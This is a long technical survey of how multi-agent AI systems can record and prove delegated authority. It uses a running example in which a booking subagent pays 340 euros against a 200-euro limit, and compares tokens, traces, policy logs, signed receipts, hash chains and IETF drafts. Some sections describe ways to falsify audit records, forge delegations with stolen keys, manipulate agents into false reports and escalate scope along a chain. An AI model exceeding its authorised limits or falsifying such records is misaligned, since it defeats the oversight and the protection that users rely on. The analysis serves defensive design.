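chain        mara, orchestrator, purchase-agent
planner      purchase-agent
executor     purchase-agent
tool         pay
authority    one train to Lyon, at most 200 EUR
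constraints  price at most 200 EUR: violated
```

The richer trace is the better record on this point because this entry shows both the permission and the violation, which resolves a question that CIM leaves open.

Mishra and Sharad anticipate the objection and reply that a trace can carry a string called `delegation_id` without making searches by delegation reliable. If nobody has agreed when to create a new identifier, how to connect it to its parent or what a missing value means, two companies' strings can't be compared. A user identifier couldn't separate the two tasks in the example at all, because all six events belong to Mara. Even the chain in *SARC*'s entry would be the same for both payments, so only their different limits would distinguish them.

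The reply is convincing against a bare string, but not against a well-defined attribute. OpenTelemetry could cover most of the invariants by specifying that a delegation identifier is unique, has an optional parent and takes the value "unknown" when the context is missing. Binding integrity would still need a component that checks who issued the identifier, but Kube Agentic Networking's spans already come from gateways and similar proxies. Mishra and Sharad say that CIM doesn't depend on a particular transport and could use OpenTelemetry. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who writes the identifier and which rules apply to it.

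The simpler approach is most likely to fail at propagation. AgentEnsemble's *OpenTelemetry Tracing Fidelity*, a design document for an agent framework, lists delegation events among those the framework couldn't match to a task's span because they had no task number. Relying on OpenTelemetry's current context would not reliably fix this, because that context belongs to a single thread and the framework can run tasks in parallel. Since the connection can be lost inside one program, it can also be lost in a queue between two companies.

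CIM has the same weakness, though. A gateway that receives Mara's retry an hour later can't match it to a delegation unless the job still carries an identifier or the gateway stored one for it. If the queue has dropped the identifier, CIM gives "unknown", and a span attribute would probably be empty.

Mishra and Sharad name a free-form delegation attribute as a natural competitor to their model, but it isn't among the three baselines they tested. A fairer experiment would give both approaches the same queues, remove the identifiers from a known share of handoffs, and count the payments each approach assigned to the wrong customer.

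## How can a record show that an action was authorized?

If the queue had kept a delegation identifier, an auditor could connect the 340-euro payment to Mara's request. The auditor would still need to know what the request allowed, and whether any component checked the payment against the request before the money moved. Engineers have proposed recording this information in several places, including access tokens, traces, policy engine logs and receipts that users sign in advance.

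### What the record has to contain

An authority record for a single action needs seven items. The values below assume that Mara's permission runs until 18:00 on the day of the booking.

| Item | Value for the 340-euro payment | What an auditor couldn't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Mara | Whose permission the payment relied on |
| Delegate | The purchase subagent, through the orchestrator | Whether this agent had received the permission |
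| Scope | One train to Lyon | Whether the permission covered a hotel too |
| Limits | 200 euros | Whether 340 euros was too much |
| Expiry | 18:00 | Whether the retry came too late |
| Policy decision | "Allow", with the rule and its inputs | Whether any component checked the payment |
| Action covered | The payment at 10:03 | Which payment the decision applied to |

A company could store these items as three kinds of entry. A grant entry records authority being passed on, a decision entry records a rule being applied to a request, and an action entry records what happened next.

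```
grants
id  from          to              scope             limit    until  parent
g1  mara          orchestrator    1 train to Lyon   200 EUR  18:00  none
g2  orchestrator  search-agent    search for fares  200 EUR  18:00  g1
g3  orchestrator  purchase-agent  1 train to Lyon   none     18:00  g1

decision
id  time      grant  input        rule                    result
d1  10:03:21  g3     pay 340 EUR  purchase-agent may pay  allow

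action
id  time      decision  result
a1  10:03:22  d1        payment of 340 EUR succeeded
```

The limit disappears between `g1` and `g3`, when the orchestrator gives the purchase to the subagent. The search subagent still had it in `g2`.

A program could find this mistake by comparing each grant with its parent, but the record format has to define what an empty field means. If an empty limit means "no limit", `g3` gives the subagent more authority than the orchestrator had, and the program can raise an alarm at 09:02, an hour before the successful payment. If it means "same as the parent", the subagent's limit is still 200 euros, as under the overlap rule in *Bounded Agents*. In that case the handoff was harmless and the payment itself is the violation. The program finds a fault under either definition, but the fault is in a different component, which could matter if the orchestrator and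 the subagent belong to different companies.

The decision entry needs to include its inputs for a similar reason. If it recorded only "allow", an auditor couldn't tell whether the check compared 340 with 200 and got the answer wrong or never received a limit. The input in `d1` contains only the price, so the auditor knows that the check received no limit.

### Actors inside an OAuth token

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program use a person's account at another service without the person's password. The program presents an access token, a credential that an authorization server issues for a limited time. RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), lets a program exchange one token for another, for example to act on somebody's behalf. For the Lyon booking, this could work as follows:

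1. Mara approves the booking. The authorization server gives the orchestrator a token with Mara as the subject and the orchestrator as the actor.
2. The orchestrator passes this token to the purchase subagent.
3. The subagent sends it to the authorization server as the `subject_token`, along with proof of its own identity as the `actor_token`. It also names the service it wants to call and the scope it wants.
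4. The server applies its own policy. If it agrees, it issues a new token for the payment service.

The contents of the new token might look like this, with the expiry in seconds since 1970:

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.example",
  "sub": "mara",
  "scope": "rail.purchase",
  "exp": 1791223200,
  "act": {
    "sub": "purchase-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
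  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` claim identifies Mara as the subject. The outer `act` claim identifies the current actor, and the `act` claim nested inside it identifies the previous one. In a longer chain, the most deeply nested actor is the earliest.

Under RFC 8693, the payment service must consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor, here the purchase subagent, when deciding whether to grant access. Earlier actors in the chain are "informational only", so the service can't refuse the purchase just because the orchestrator was involved, even if that orchestrator often drops limits. An auditor can still use the nested names to reconstruct who passed the work to whom.

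But the token doesn't show what authority each party held. Claims inside `act` only identify the actor, so an expiry, for example, has no meaning there. The token has one scope for the whole chain, so the auditor can't see how the scope changed between agents. The authorization server would have to log each exchange to record those changes.

An ordinary OAuth scope is a short string with no standard place for a price. RFC 9396, *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (2023), adds a structured field, `authorization_details`, where the payment service could define a maximum amount. If the authorization server had copied Mara's 200-euro limit into the subagent's token, the limit would have reached the payment service even though the orchestrator left it out of its message.

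The chain is only complete if every agent exchanges its token. If the subagent uses the orchestrator's token, the payment service receives a token that names the orchestrator as the current actor and omits the subagent. RFC 8693 also allows impersonation, where the new token doesn't name an actor and the subagent is indistinguishable from Mara.

Authorization is even harder to show when a delegation chain crosses company boundaries. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) argues that existing token mechanisms assume a single trust domain and few delegations. Mara's booking has few delegations, but the payment service belongs to another company and would have to trust an authorization server that it doesn't run.

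### Recording the decision when the call arrives

Operators normally keep access tokens out of traces, because anyone who can read a valid token may be able to use it. The decision to accept a call therefore needs its own record.

Kube Agentic Networking proposes putting this record in the trace with two attributes. `event.action` records whether the gateway allowed or denied the call, and `event.outcome` records whether the check itself worked. In the proposal's main example, an agent tries to delete a customer's data, and the gateway denies the call because the user's role, `support_agent`, lacks the privilege. `event.action` is then `deny`, while `event.outcome` is `success` because the check worked. An auditor who searched for `success` to find permitted calls would also get this denied one.

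`security_rule.implicit` on the deciding rule's span marks a default refusal, to distinguish it from a written rule of the same name. Gateways may also record rules that did not affect the decision and whether each one matched.

For Mara's payment, the trace might contain a rule called `purchase-agent-may-pay` with the action `allow`. This would show that a rule permitted the call, but the rule might have checked only the agent's name. The proposal has no attribute for a limit or an expiry, and the baggage it specifies contains only user and agent identifiers.

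A gateway could check the price, though, by reading the amount in the call to `pay`. The proposal gives a similar example, in which a gateway reads the body of an email that an agent is trying to send, finds a social security number and a card number, and blocks the call. A rule for `pay` would still need a source for the number 200.

Some companies let a separate policy engine make these decisions. A policy engine is a program that applies written rules to a request and returns an answer. Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine, can log every decision it makes. According to its documentation, an entry can include the version of the policy, the input, the result and the identifier of the trace. An entry for Mara's payment might contain this:

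```
{
  "decision_id": "d1",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-05T10:03:21Z",
  "trace_id": "19d4...",
  "bundles": { "travel": { "revision": "41" } },
  "path": "travel/payment/allow",
  "input": { "agent": "purchase-agent", "tool": "pay",
             "amount": 340, "grant": "g3" },
  "result": true
}
```

This record explains the decision better than the gateway's span does, because the auditor can rerun the decision. Unlike an agent, a policy engine normally gives the same answer to the same input. The auditor could load revision 41 of the policy, confirm that it allows the payment, and then add a limit of 200 to the input. If the engine now refuses the payment, the price rule was fine and nobody supplied the limit. If it still allows the payment, revision 41 had no rule about prices.

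The entry doesn't prove that the payment happened or that a refusal would have stopped it, because the engine only returns a decision and another program has to enforce it. The auditor therefore has to match the decision with a record of the action, using the trace identifier or a decision identifier. An operator may also have configured the engine to remove sensitive inputs, possibly including the price, from its log.

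### Sending the permission with the call

The grant `g3` in the decision log helps only if the auditor can look it up. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose sending more of this information with each call to another agent or tool. The call carries a delegation identifier, the parent delegation, the original intent, any obligations under the company's policies, and the trace context. Each delegation also has an expiry, rules for revoking it, and a scope that must not exceed its parent's.

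For the Lyon booking, the payment request would arrive with a reference to `g3`, its link to `g1` and Mara's original intent. A control component that followed the scope rule should have rejected `g3` at 09:02 if it treated the price as part of the scope. Mishra and Sharad's delegation records connect the same events but don't include a scope that a program could compare.

Sharma and Shah's document is a draft of a reference architecture. It leaves how programs should encode these fields in messages to later specifications, most of which they have not yet published, so their proposal is more a list of requirements than something a developer could adopt now. They don't claim to have measured any benefit.

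They also give a harder example than Mara's. A user asks an agent to "investigate the failed deployment", and the agent might then read files, start programs, open network connections, use credentials and change configurations. Mara's limit is a number, so a program can compare it with a price, but no similar comparison shows whether investigating a failure includes changing a configuration file. Somebody first has to translate the request into permitted operations, and even a complete lineage could accurately record a translation that is wrong.

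### Signing a receipt before the action

The companies that run agents write most of the records described so far. If Mara asked for a refund, the orchestrator's operator could claim that she had agreed to any price, and she might be unable to disprove it. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes that the user sign a receipt before the agent does anything. The user's software publishes the receipt to an append-only log, and the agent must verify the receipt before each action.

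Here is part of a receipt that Mara might sign:

```
"scope": {
  "allowedActions": [
    { "operation": "read",    "resource": "rail/fares/lyon" },
    { "operation": "execute", "resource": "rail/purchase/lyon" }
  ],
  "deniedActions": []
},
"boundaries": ["deny:write:*", "deny:delete:*", "deny:execute:*"],
"timeWindow": {
  "notBefore": "2026-10-05T09:02:00Z",
  "notAfter":  "2026-10-05T18:00:00Z"
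},
"operatorInstructionsHash": "sha256:4be1...",
"metadata": { "x-max-price-eur": 200 }
```

The boundaries are prohibitions that the operator can't waive. The ones shown are Nelson's recommended default, which denies changes to anything the receipt doesn't explicitly allow. The time window depends on the log's clock, so changing the clock on Mara's phone wouldn't extend her permission.

An allowed action has two fields, an operation and a resource, and neither is meant for an amount like the 200-euro limit. Nelson also prohibits natural language in the scope. An optional field for a more structured scope might hold the limit. Here, Mara's software puts it in the metadata instead. Her signature covers the metadata, so she could later show that she had set a limit. But verifiers must ignore metadata they don't recognize, so the agent could verify this receipt and still pay 340 euros.

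The `operatorInstructionsHash` field contains a fingerprint of the operator's instructions to the agent at the time Mara signed. If the operator changes them afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches. Checking it wouldn't reveal the mistake in her booking, because the orchestrator wrote its faulty message during the run and the operator's instructions probably stayed the same.

Nelson uses sub-receipts for work that an orchestrator delegates. The orchestrator signs a receipt for the purchase subagent that refers to Mara's receipt, and a verifier checks that the new receipt's scope fits within hers. If the limit is only in the metadata, the verifier probably won't compare it. An action outside the original scope, such as booking a hotel, would need a small additional receipt.

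Few users could list in advance every resource an agent will need, so Nelson proposes first running the agent in a sandbox, where it can't affect anything real. The software records each resource the agent tries to use and turns the list into a draft scope. The user reads a plain-language summary before signing. For Mara, the summary might mention searching for fares, paying and issuing a ticket. A practice run would be less useful for setting a price limit, since it doesn't show how much she is willing to spend.

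A receipt can also list the sources whose instructions the agent may follow, such as the user or a verified tool. A verifier must then reject any action that came from another source. But labeling the source correctly requires identifying which text led the agent to act, and a trace usually can't show that.

The table compares what each approach could contribute to an investigation of the 340-euro payment.

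| Approach | When the record is made | What it could show | What might be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token with nested actors | Before the call | Mara as the subject, and the order of the agents | The scope at each handoff |
| Permission attributes in a trace | When a gateway checks the call | The rule that allowed the payment | Mara's limit and expiry |
| Policy-decision log | When the engine answers | The policy version, inputs and result | Whether the payment followed |
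| Lineage sent with the trace | At each handoff | Where the orchestrator dropped the limit | An agreed format |
| Signed receipt | Before the first action | What Mara's software signed | A standard field for a price limit |

These approaches can be combined. A company could put the limit in a token, have a policy engine compare that limit with the price, and store the decision's identifier on the payment span. This would probably cover Mara's case with existing technology, as long as the token, policy engine and span all used the same identifier for the grant.

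### Audit records at the IETF

Kühlewind and Birkholz designed their *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) to make such combinations work between companies that have never agreed on identifiers. They published the first version in May and revised it in September. The architecture has four types of record, and each party writes the records about its own part.

| Record | What it would contain for the Lyon booking |
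|---|---|
| Interaction | Mara's request with the 200-euro limit, and any approval or refusal |
| Delegation | The orchestrator's assignment to the purchase subagent, with scope and constraints |
| Authorization transition | Each grant, approval, narrowing, revocation or expiry |
| Action | The 340-euro payment, as observed where it took effect |

The records are connected by a shared context, which HTTP headers could carry. It covers the trace, the previous event, the current actor, the party that actor represents, the delegation chain and the current state of the authorization. Kühlewind and Birkholz say that W3C's trace context could serve as a basis but would need extensions for identity, delegation and authorization. The records are for later review, and using them to block actions is outside the architecture's scope.

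An auditor can replay the authorization transitions to find out which permissions were in force at any moment. The draft's examples illustrate this, probably by accident. They all share one trace identifier and involve a single user. At 10:00 an agent creates a calendar event using the permission `calendar.write`. At 10:02 the user approves extending the scope from `calendar.read` to include `calendar.write`. If these records came from a real run, the agent would have acted two minutes before it had permission. At 10:01 the same agent also gives a subagent permission to send email, which no other example shows the agent having.

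Kühlewind and Birkholz wrote the examples to illustrate the format, not to record a single run. Still, a reader could find both problems from the records alone. The action record lists `calendar.write` as the agent's scope, so an auditor who trusted that field and didn't replay the transitions would miss the first problem.

The draft leaves other details unsettled. In its text, the user is the subject of every token issued for a run, but in its example token the subject is the agent. The delegation chain appears both as a nested `act` claim in the token and as a simple list of names in the audit context, and the draft doesn't define how to reconcile them if they differ. The field names are placeholders. The example delegation's only constraint is an expiry, so a price limit would need another field.

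The IETF normally develops standards in working groups. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposes one that would define common audit records and a way to pass audit context between services, building on OAuth and other existing protocols. In May, Kühlewind asked for a "birds of a feather" (BoF) session, where IETF participants discuss whether the work is worth doing, with Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft as fellow proponents.

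In early feedback, Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on connecting delegation chains when one step uses cookies or API keys instead of OAuth. In Mara's case, the railway's payment service might well accept only the travel company's API key. The call would then arrive without any record of Mara or the agents, and the travel company would have to reconnect the chain on its own side.

The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July 2026, and the request's public history doesn't include a reason. Its meeting in Vienna later that month included five BoF sessions, three of them about communication and coordination between AI agents (IETF, 2026), so the rejection doesn't suggest a general lack of interest in agents. Kühlewind and Birkholz revised their architecture two months later, but AUDIT is not a working group.

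Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a more specific log format. Each record has 11 mandatory fields, including the agent, its version, the session, the type of action and the outcome. An entry for Mara's payment could include these values:

```
agent_id        urn:agent:purchase-agent.example
action_type     tool_call
action_detail   tool_name        pay
                parameters_hash  51c0...
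                authorization    bearer_token
outcome         success
trust_level     L2
```

A reader could mistake two of these fields for evidence of permission. The `authorization` field describes how the subagent identified itself to the payment service, not what Mara allowed. The trust level, which runs from L0 to L4, describes how thoroughly somebody has verified the agent's identity. Bu (2026) warns about this kind of confusion in *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols*, noting that a format that merges claims about users, agents and actions into one token or record can imply more authority than the recipient can verify.

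None of the 11 mandatory fields identifies the principal. A delegation entry must identify the receiving agent and include a fingerprint of the task description, but the constraints are an optional list of text. The orchestrator could therefore leave out the 200-euro limit and still produce a valid entry. Sharif also prohibits raw inputs and outputs in the log, to protect personal data. The log would include the 340-euro price only in the fingerprint of the parameters, so the auditor would need a copy of the payment request from another system.

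These documents differ in legal and technical weight. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and each version expires after six months unless a new version replaces it. Sharif's draft aims for the standards track, but that gives it no more standing than any other individual draft.

| Document | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| RFC 8693, token exchange | Published on the IETF's standards track in January 2020 |
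| Kühlewind and Birkholz, version 01 | Individual draft; expires on 11 March 2027 |
| AUDIT working group | Not formed; the IETF declined the request for a session |
| Nelson, version 10 | Individual draft; expires on 15 December 2026 |
| Sharif, version 00 | Individual draft; this version expired on 29 September 2026 |
| Reece, version 02 | Individual draft; expires on 4 March 2027 |
| Bu, version 04 | Individual draft; expires on 4 February 2027 |
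| Kube Agentic Networking | Proposal within a Kubernetes project |
| Sharma and Shah | Research proposal, draft version 0.8 |

Nelson and Sharif both work for companies in this field, and Nelson's draft advertises a hosted service that implements the protocol. These commercial ties don't make either proposal wrong, but neither has the support an IETF standard would need.

### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

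Sharif presents the audit trail as a way to comply with Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system is on the market, and help organizations that use the system monitor its operation. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It doesn't mention delegation or the authorization of individual actions, so a log could meet these requirements without showing who permitted what, although a company might decide to record authorization failures as a sign of risk. Sharif also writes that Article 12 obliges logs to follow recognized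 standards, but that requirement was in the European Commission's 2021 proposal and isn't in the adopted law. Sharif gives a starting date of August 2026, but according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. An agent that books train tickets probably isn't a high-risk system, so Article 12 wouldn't require a log of Mara's booking.

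## What makes a delegation record trustworthy when agents or operators could falsify it?

Suppose Mara asks for her money back, and the only evidence of her limit is a table of grants that the travel company keeps on its own servers. If an employee changed 200 to 400 in one row, the 340-euro payment would appear authorized, and an auditor who opened the table a month later couldn't detect the change. A token, decision log or trace can likewise have all the right fields and still contain a false value.

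### Who writes the record?

A system in which agents write their own records is easy to build. But an agent that has misunderstood its task will also describe it wrongly, and text on a web page can manipulate an agent into reporting something false.

A delegation record is safer when the software that hosts the agent writes it, instead of the agent itself. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) assign this task to the "deployer", the service that runs an agent and controls its signing key. The agent neither holds the key nor fills in the signed fields, so a manipulated subagent can't alter its own record. The agent's operator still can, and Liu and Yu assume that the deployer's software records faithfully.

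A gateway, like the one in Mishra and Sharad's model, doesn't rely on the agent's account either, but it records only the calls that pass through it. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes an enforcement service that checks each action before it happens. The agent and the service both sign a receipt for the decision, though the second signature adds little if one company holds both keys. The receipt contains a hash of the policy that the agent's owner signed, so an auditor can tell which version was in force.

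An outside organization usually has less reason to lie, but it can only record the information it receives. The payment service could give good evidence that it charged 340 euros, but no evidence about Mara's limit.

### Why span attributes and baggage aren't evidence

An attribute such as `acme.max_price_eur=200` on an ordinary span is unsigned text. Another program with access to the trace store could export 400 under the same identifiers, and an auditor would have no signature to show which value is genuine. Baggage is even less trustworthy, because every service that passes it on can change it. A trace store can require programs to authenticate before they send spans, but this only establishes who sent a value, not whether it is true.

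Adding a hash doesn't help if nobody signs it. Liu and Yu analysed records that each contain an unsigned hash of the parent record, and considered five kinds of edit:

- inserting a record that no parent delegated
- deleting a record from the middle and reconnecting the rest
- moving a record into another chain
- changing an early record after later ones refer to it
- giving a parent more children than its policy allows

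All five got past the unsigned hashes, because whoever edits a record can calculate a new hash to match.

Many agent systems have no stronger protection than this. *HDP* cites a 2025 index of 30 deployed agent systems in which only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

### Hash chains and signatures

In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the previous one, and its own hash covers both its content $m_i$ and that earlier hash:

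$$h_i = H(m_i, h_{i-1})$$

$H$ is a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. Three records from the Lyon booking might look like this:

```
record  content                                       previous  hash
r1      mara to orchestrator: Lyon, at most 200 EUR   none      4f1a
r2      orchestrator to purchase-agent: buy ticket    4f1a      c83e
r3      purchase-agent: paid 340 EUR                  c83e      07bd
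```

If somebody changes 200 to 400 in `r1`, its hash is no longer `4f1a` and doesn't match the hash stored in `r2`. But the travel company could make the change and then recalculate all three hashes. Mara could prove that the record had changed only if her phone or somebody she trusts had kept `4f1a` since 09:02.

A digital signature makes that copy unnecessary. The signer computes it from the record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that record. If Mara's software signs `r1`, the travel company can still recalculate the hashes for a 400-euro version, but it can't produce her signature on it.

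Signing each record separately does not reveal when a record has been deleted. If the company deletes `r2`, the signatures on `r1` and `r3` remain valid, and the payment seems to follow directly from Mara's request. In Liu and Yu's analysis, separate signatures stop three of the five edits but not this one. Each signature therefore has to cover the previous record's hash as well as the record's own content.

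Signing the chain doesn't stop a signer from cheating. The orchestrator's operator could sign two versions of `r2`, one with the limit and one without, and show them to different people. Somebody could also withhold `r3`. Liu and Yu have every record include its depth in the chain, which exposes missing earlier records. If only the last record is missing, however, the rest are still consistent, and an auditor would have to notice that Mara has a ticket with no record.

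### Append-only logs and receipts

An append-only log makes it harder to keep two versions of a record or to drop one later. The operator arranges the hashes of all records in a tree and signs the value at the top, called the root. For four records, the root is:

$$\text{root} = H\bigl(H(h_1, h_2),\; H(h_3, h_4)\bigr)$$

To prove that `r1` is in the log, the operator supplies $h_2$ and $H(h_3, h_4)$. Mara's software combines them with $h_1$ and checks that the result equals the signed root. With a million records, the proof needs about 20 hashes. The proof and the signed root form a receipt. If Mara's phone holds a receipt for `r1` and the company later produces a log without `r1`, she can prove that the company signed a log that included it. A second kind of proof shows that today's log still begins with all of yesterday's records in the same order.

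An operator could still show Mara one log and the auditor another, each with valid proofs. Two different signed roots for a log of the same size would expose this, but only if Mara and the auditor compared them.

*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) applies this technique to agents, as part of a family of proposed protocols called AGTP. The platform that issues an agent's identity runs the log and signs every entry, so the agent can't forge its own history. The proposal also assigns "witnesses" to countersign the log's roots and "monitors" to look for conflicting ones, but leaves the rules for both to a later revision.

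Hood's log would not help Mara much as it stands. The five types of event it must accept concern an agent's identity, such as its creation, suspension and revocation, and don't include delegations or payments. A platform could register more types, but only the log's operator may submit entries, so Mara couldn't add her own statement of her limit. The operator could also leave out an event that embarrassed it, and no proof about the tree could reveal the omission.

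The draft also has a circular dependency. An agent's first log entry must contain its identifier, which is a hash of its identity document. But that document must already contain the receipt for the same log entry, so a platform can't finish either one first. Hood could fix this by leaving the receipt out of the hash.

### Why both sides should sign a delegation

A stolen key defeats protections that depend on a single signature. Suppose a separate booking agency runs the purchase subagent, and somebody steals the agency's signing key. The thief could buy a ticket and write a record claiming that Mara's orchestrator had delegated the purchase. Liu and Yu examine whether a verifier would accept that claim under three ways of recording ancestry:

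- In a signed linked list, the child's deployer signs its record, which includes a hash of the parent's record.
- In the Merkle variant, the child's deployer signs a root that covers all the records before it, as in an append-only log.
- In the co-signed design, the parent's and the child's deployers both sign the delegation.

The linked list and the Merkle variant accept the false claim. The thief can calculate the hash of any parent record they can see and sign the new record with the stolen key, and the parent's deployer never has to approve anything. For the co-signed design, both parties sign the same data $\tau$:

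$$\tau = \bigl(\text{label},\; H(v_{\text{parent}}),\; v_{\text{child}}\bigr), \qquad \sigma = \bigl(\text{Sig}_{\text{parent}}(\tau),\; \text{Sig}_{\text{child}}(\tau)\bigr)$$

Here $v_{\text{parent}}$ and $v_{\text{child}}$ are the two records, with the child's list of signatures still empty. The label stops anyone from reusing the signatures in another protocol. The thief can't produce the first signature without the orchestrator's key, so the verifier rejects the claim.

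| Stolen key | What the thief tries to do | Linked list or Merkle variant | Co-signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child's | Claim a parent that never delegated | Accepted | Rejected |
| The parent's | Rewrite the parent's record after the child has referred to it | Rejected | Rejected |
| One deployer's, where it runs several agents in a row | Rewrite all its later records | Accepted | Accepted |
| Both the parent's and the child's | Invent a delegation between them | Accepted | Accepted |

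Liu and Yu prove the first row formally, but the proof is short because a design that doesn't require the parent's signature can't detect that it is missing. The third row matters more for Mara. If one travel company runs both the orchestrator and the purchase subagent, it can rewrite the delegation between them under any of the designs, because co-signing helps only when the two signers are independent.

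The parent's deployer must also be online when the child asks for the deployer's signature. If the deployer refuses or doesn't answer, the delegation fails.

Liu and Yu tested the designs in a small working system with three separate programs on one computer. A parent found a child agent over A2A and sent it a task. The child called an MCP tool, and a local language model wrote the answer. They ran 30 tasks under each condition:

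| Condition | Mean time per task | Evidence per task | Claim signed with only the child's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 770.8 ms | 0 bytes | Impossible to check |
| Linked list | 826.2 ms | 1,868 bytes | Accepted |
| Co-signed | 813.1 ms | 2,096 bytes | Rejected |

All 30 co-signed tasks passed verification. The difference of about 42 milliseconds from the runs without evidence is only a rough estimate of the added time, because the linked list took longer than the co-signed design despite requiring less work, probably due to ordinary variation in the model's speed. When Liu and Yu timed the steps directly, creating the evidence took 11.6 milliseconds and checking it took 16.7, while the model took 681.3 milliseconds to generate its answer.

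In this test, the parent signed after the child had called its tool and written its answer, because the signed data includes a hash of that answer. If the purchase subagent worked the same way, the orchestrator's deployer would receive the record after the 340 euros had left Mara's account. The deployer could then refuse to sign but couldn't stop the payment. It could also sign without learning the price, because the hash doesn't reveal the answer's text.

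A second test ran on three Amazon cloud servers in different availability zones. All 1,000 valid paths passed, and the evidence took an average of 3.7 milliseconds to create and 5.0 to check. The verifier also rejected a repeated record, an unregistered parent and a revoked key. These times exclude encrypted connections and a production key-management service, so times in production would be higher. In a separate check, the verifier rejected all 27,000 records that Liu and Yu had altered. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, also reports that a tamper-evident audit record behaved as designed. These results show that programmers implemented the rules correctly, but they can't show how well the rules would withstand an attacker who found a weakness nobody had listed.

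### Two protocols for signed delegation

A Human Delegation Provenance (*HDP*) token begins with a person's name or identifier and what that person authorized, and the issuer signs both. Each agent then adds a "hop" with a summary of what it intends to do. The signature on each hop covers the first signature and all earlier hops. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check the whole token offline.

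In version 0.1, however, the issuer's key signs every hop, so a valid hop proves that the issuer recorded it but not that the purchase subagent wrote it. Either the issuer has to be available each time an agent extends the chain, or the agents need copies of its private key, and any of them could then invent hops for the others. *HDP* plans separate keys for agents in version 0.2. The token also doesn't record how many hops it should have, so somebody could remove the last one and the rest would still pass verification.

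Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, describes the Agent Identity Protocol, in which each party that delegates signs its own block. Here is how a token for the Lyon booking might look:

```
block 0  authority    signed by Mara's software
         tools: search, pay     budget: 20000 cents    expires: 10:00
block 1  delegation   signed by the orchestrator
         to: purchase-agent     tools: pay
         context: "buy the ticket to Lyon"
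block 2  completion   signed by the purchase subagent
         status: completed      cost: 34000 cents
```

The orchestrator left the budget out of block 1, but the verifier evaluates all the blocks together, so the ceiling in block 0 still applies. If the orchestrator had written a budget of 40,000 cents, the token would have failed verification. The token's design thus enforces the narrowing rule from *Bounded Agents*.

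It might still not have stopped the purchase. According to Prakash, when a call is made, the verifier checks only that the declared budget isn't negative, and doesn't add up what an agent has spent. The payment service would have to compare its own price with the ceiling. An auditor could later compare the two amounts in the token, provided the subagent had reported its cost truthfully. Completion blocks are optional and self-reported by default, although the delegator or an outside party can add a signed confirmation.

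| | *HDP*, version 0.1 | Agent Identity Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs each delegation | The issuer | The party that delegates |
| Scope | One for the whole chain | Can narrow at each delegation |
| Where Mara's 200-euro limit would go | In a free-text field for her intent | In the budget |
| Who checks actions against the scope | The application | The verifier, for tools and depth; the application, for total spending |
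| Lifetime | 24 hours by default | Preferably under an hour |

Token lifetimes could have accidentally determined the outcome of Mara's case. A token issued at 09:02 with a lifetime of less than an hour would have expired before the retry at 10:03, so the payment service would have refused it whatever the price. An *HDP* token would still have been valid, but only if the queue had kept the same session, because *HDP* ties each token to one session.

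In their comparison, Liu and Yu mark the Agent Identity Protocol as lacking the parent's co-signature, but this seems to depend partly on how "co-signature" is defined. If the delegating party signs each delegation block, as Prakash describes, a thief with only the purchase subagent's key couldn't claim the orchestrator as its parent. However, the block lacks the subagent's own signature, so the orchestrator could name a subagent that had never accepted the work.

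Prakash reports that the protocol rejected all 600 attempted attacks. These were six attacks tried 100 times each, and a program that applies fixed rules will normally respond the same way to each repetition. One of the six was a delegation with an empty context field, which the protocol forbids, but a context of "x" would apparently pass. The protocol does not address key theft or misuse within the permitted scope.

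Neither protocol is a standard; both are Internet-Drafts. Dalugoda (2026) published a third revision of *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* on 6 October, and Prakash (2026) published a first revision of *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* on 19 August. Another Internet-Draft with the name *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* builds on W3C's decentralized identifiers instead, so developers need to check which one they are reading about.

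### Does anything check that authority narrows?

An agent's authority can grow along a delegation chain even when every signature is valid. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) tested this in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* with a hypothetical healthcare claim. A client asks a patient's agent for a reimbursement, and the patient's agent contacts a hospital's agent, which contacts an insurer's. Each request carries the sending agent's signature and separate evidence of the authority that began with the client's request.

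The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including impersonation, altered requests, repeated requests and expired permissions. In the remaining attack, Donno and colleagues added permission to approve reimbursements to the scope that the patient's agent grants the hospital's agent. The delegation path check still passed because it compares only the participants and the destination. They ran this check in isolation, so the result doesn't show that an outsider could have got such a change through the whole system.

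A second experiment, which the 15 attacks don't include, is more worrying. The parties protected the evidence of authority with a shared secret key, and anyone who has such a key can create valid evidence as well as check it. The hospital's agent raised the maximum claim from 120 to 9,000 euros and created new evidence to match. Every check at the insurer passed. In the notation of Donno and colleagues, where $K_A$ is the shared key:

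$$\text{valid code} \Rightarrow \text{made by a holder of } K_A, \qquad \text{valid code} \not\Rightarrow \text{authority unchanged since the origin}$$

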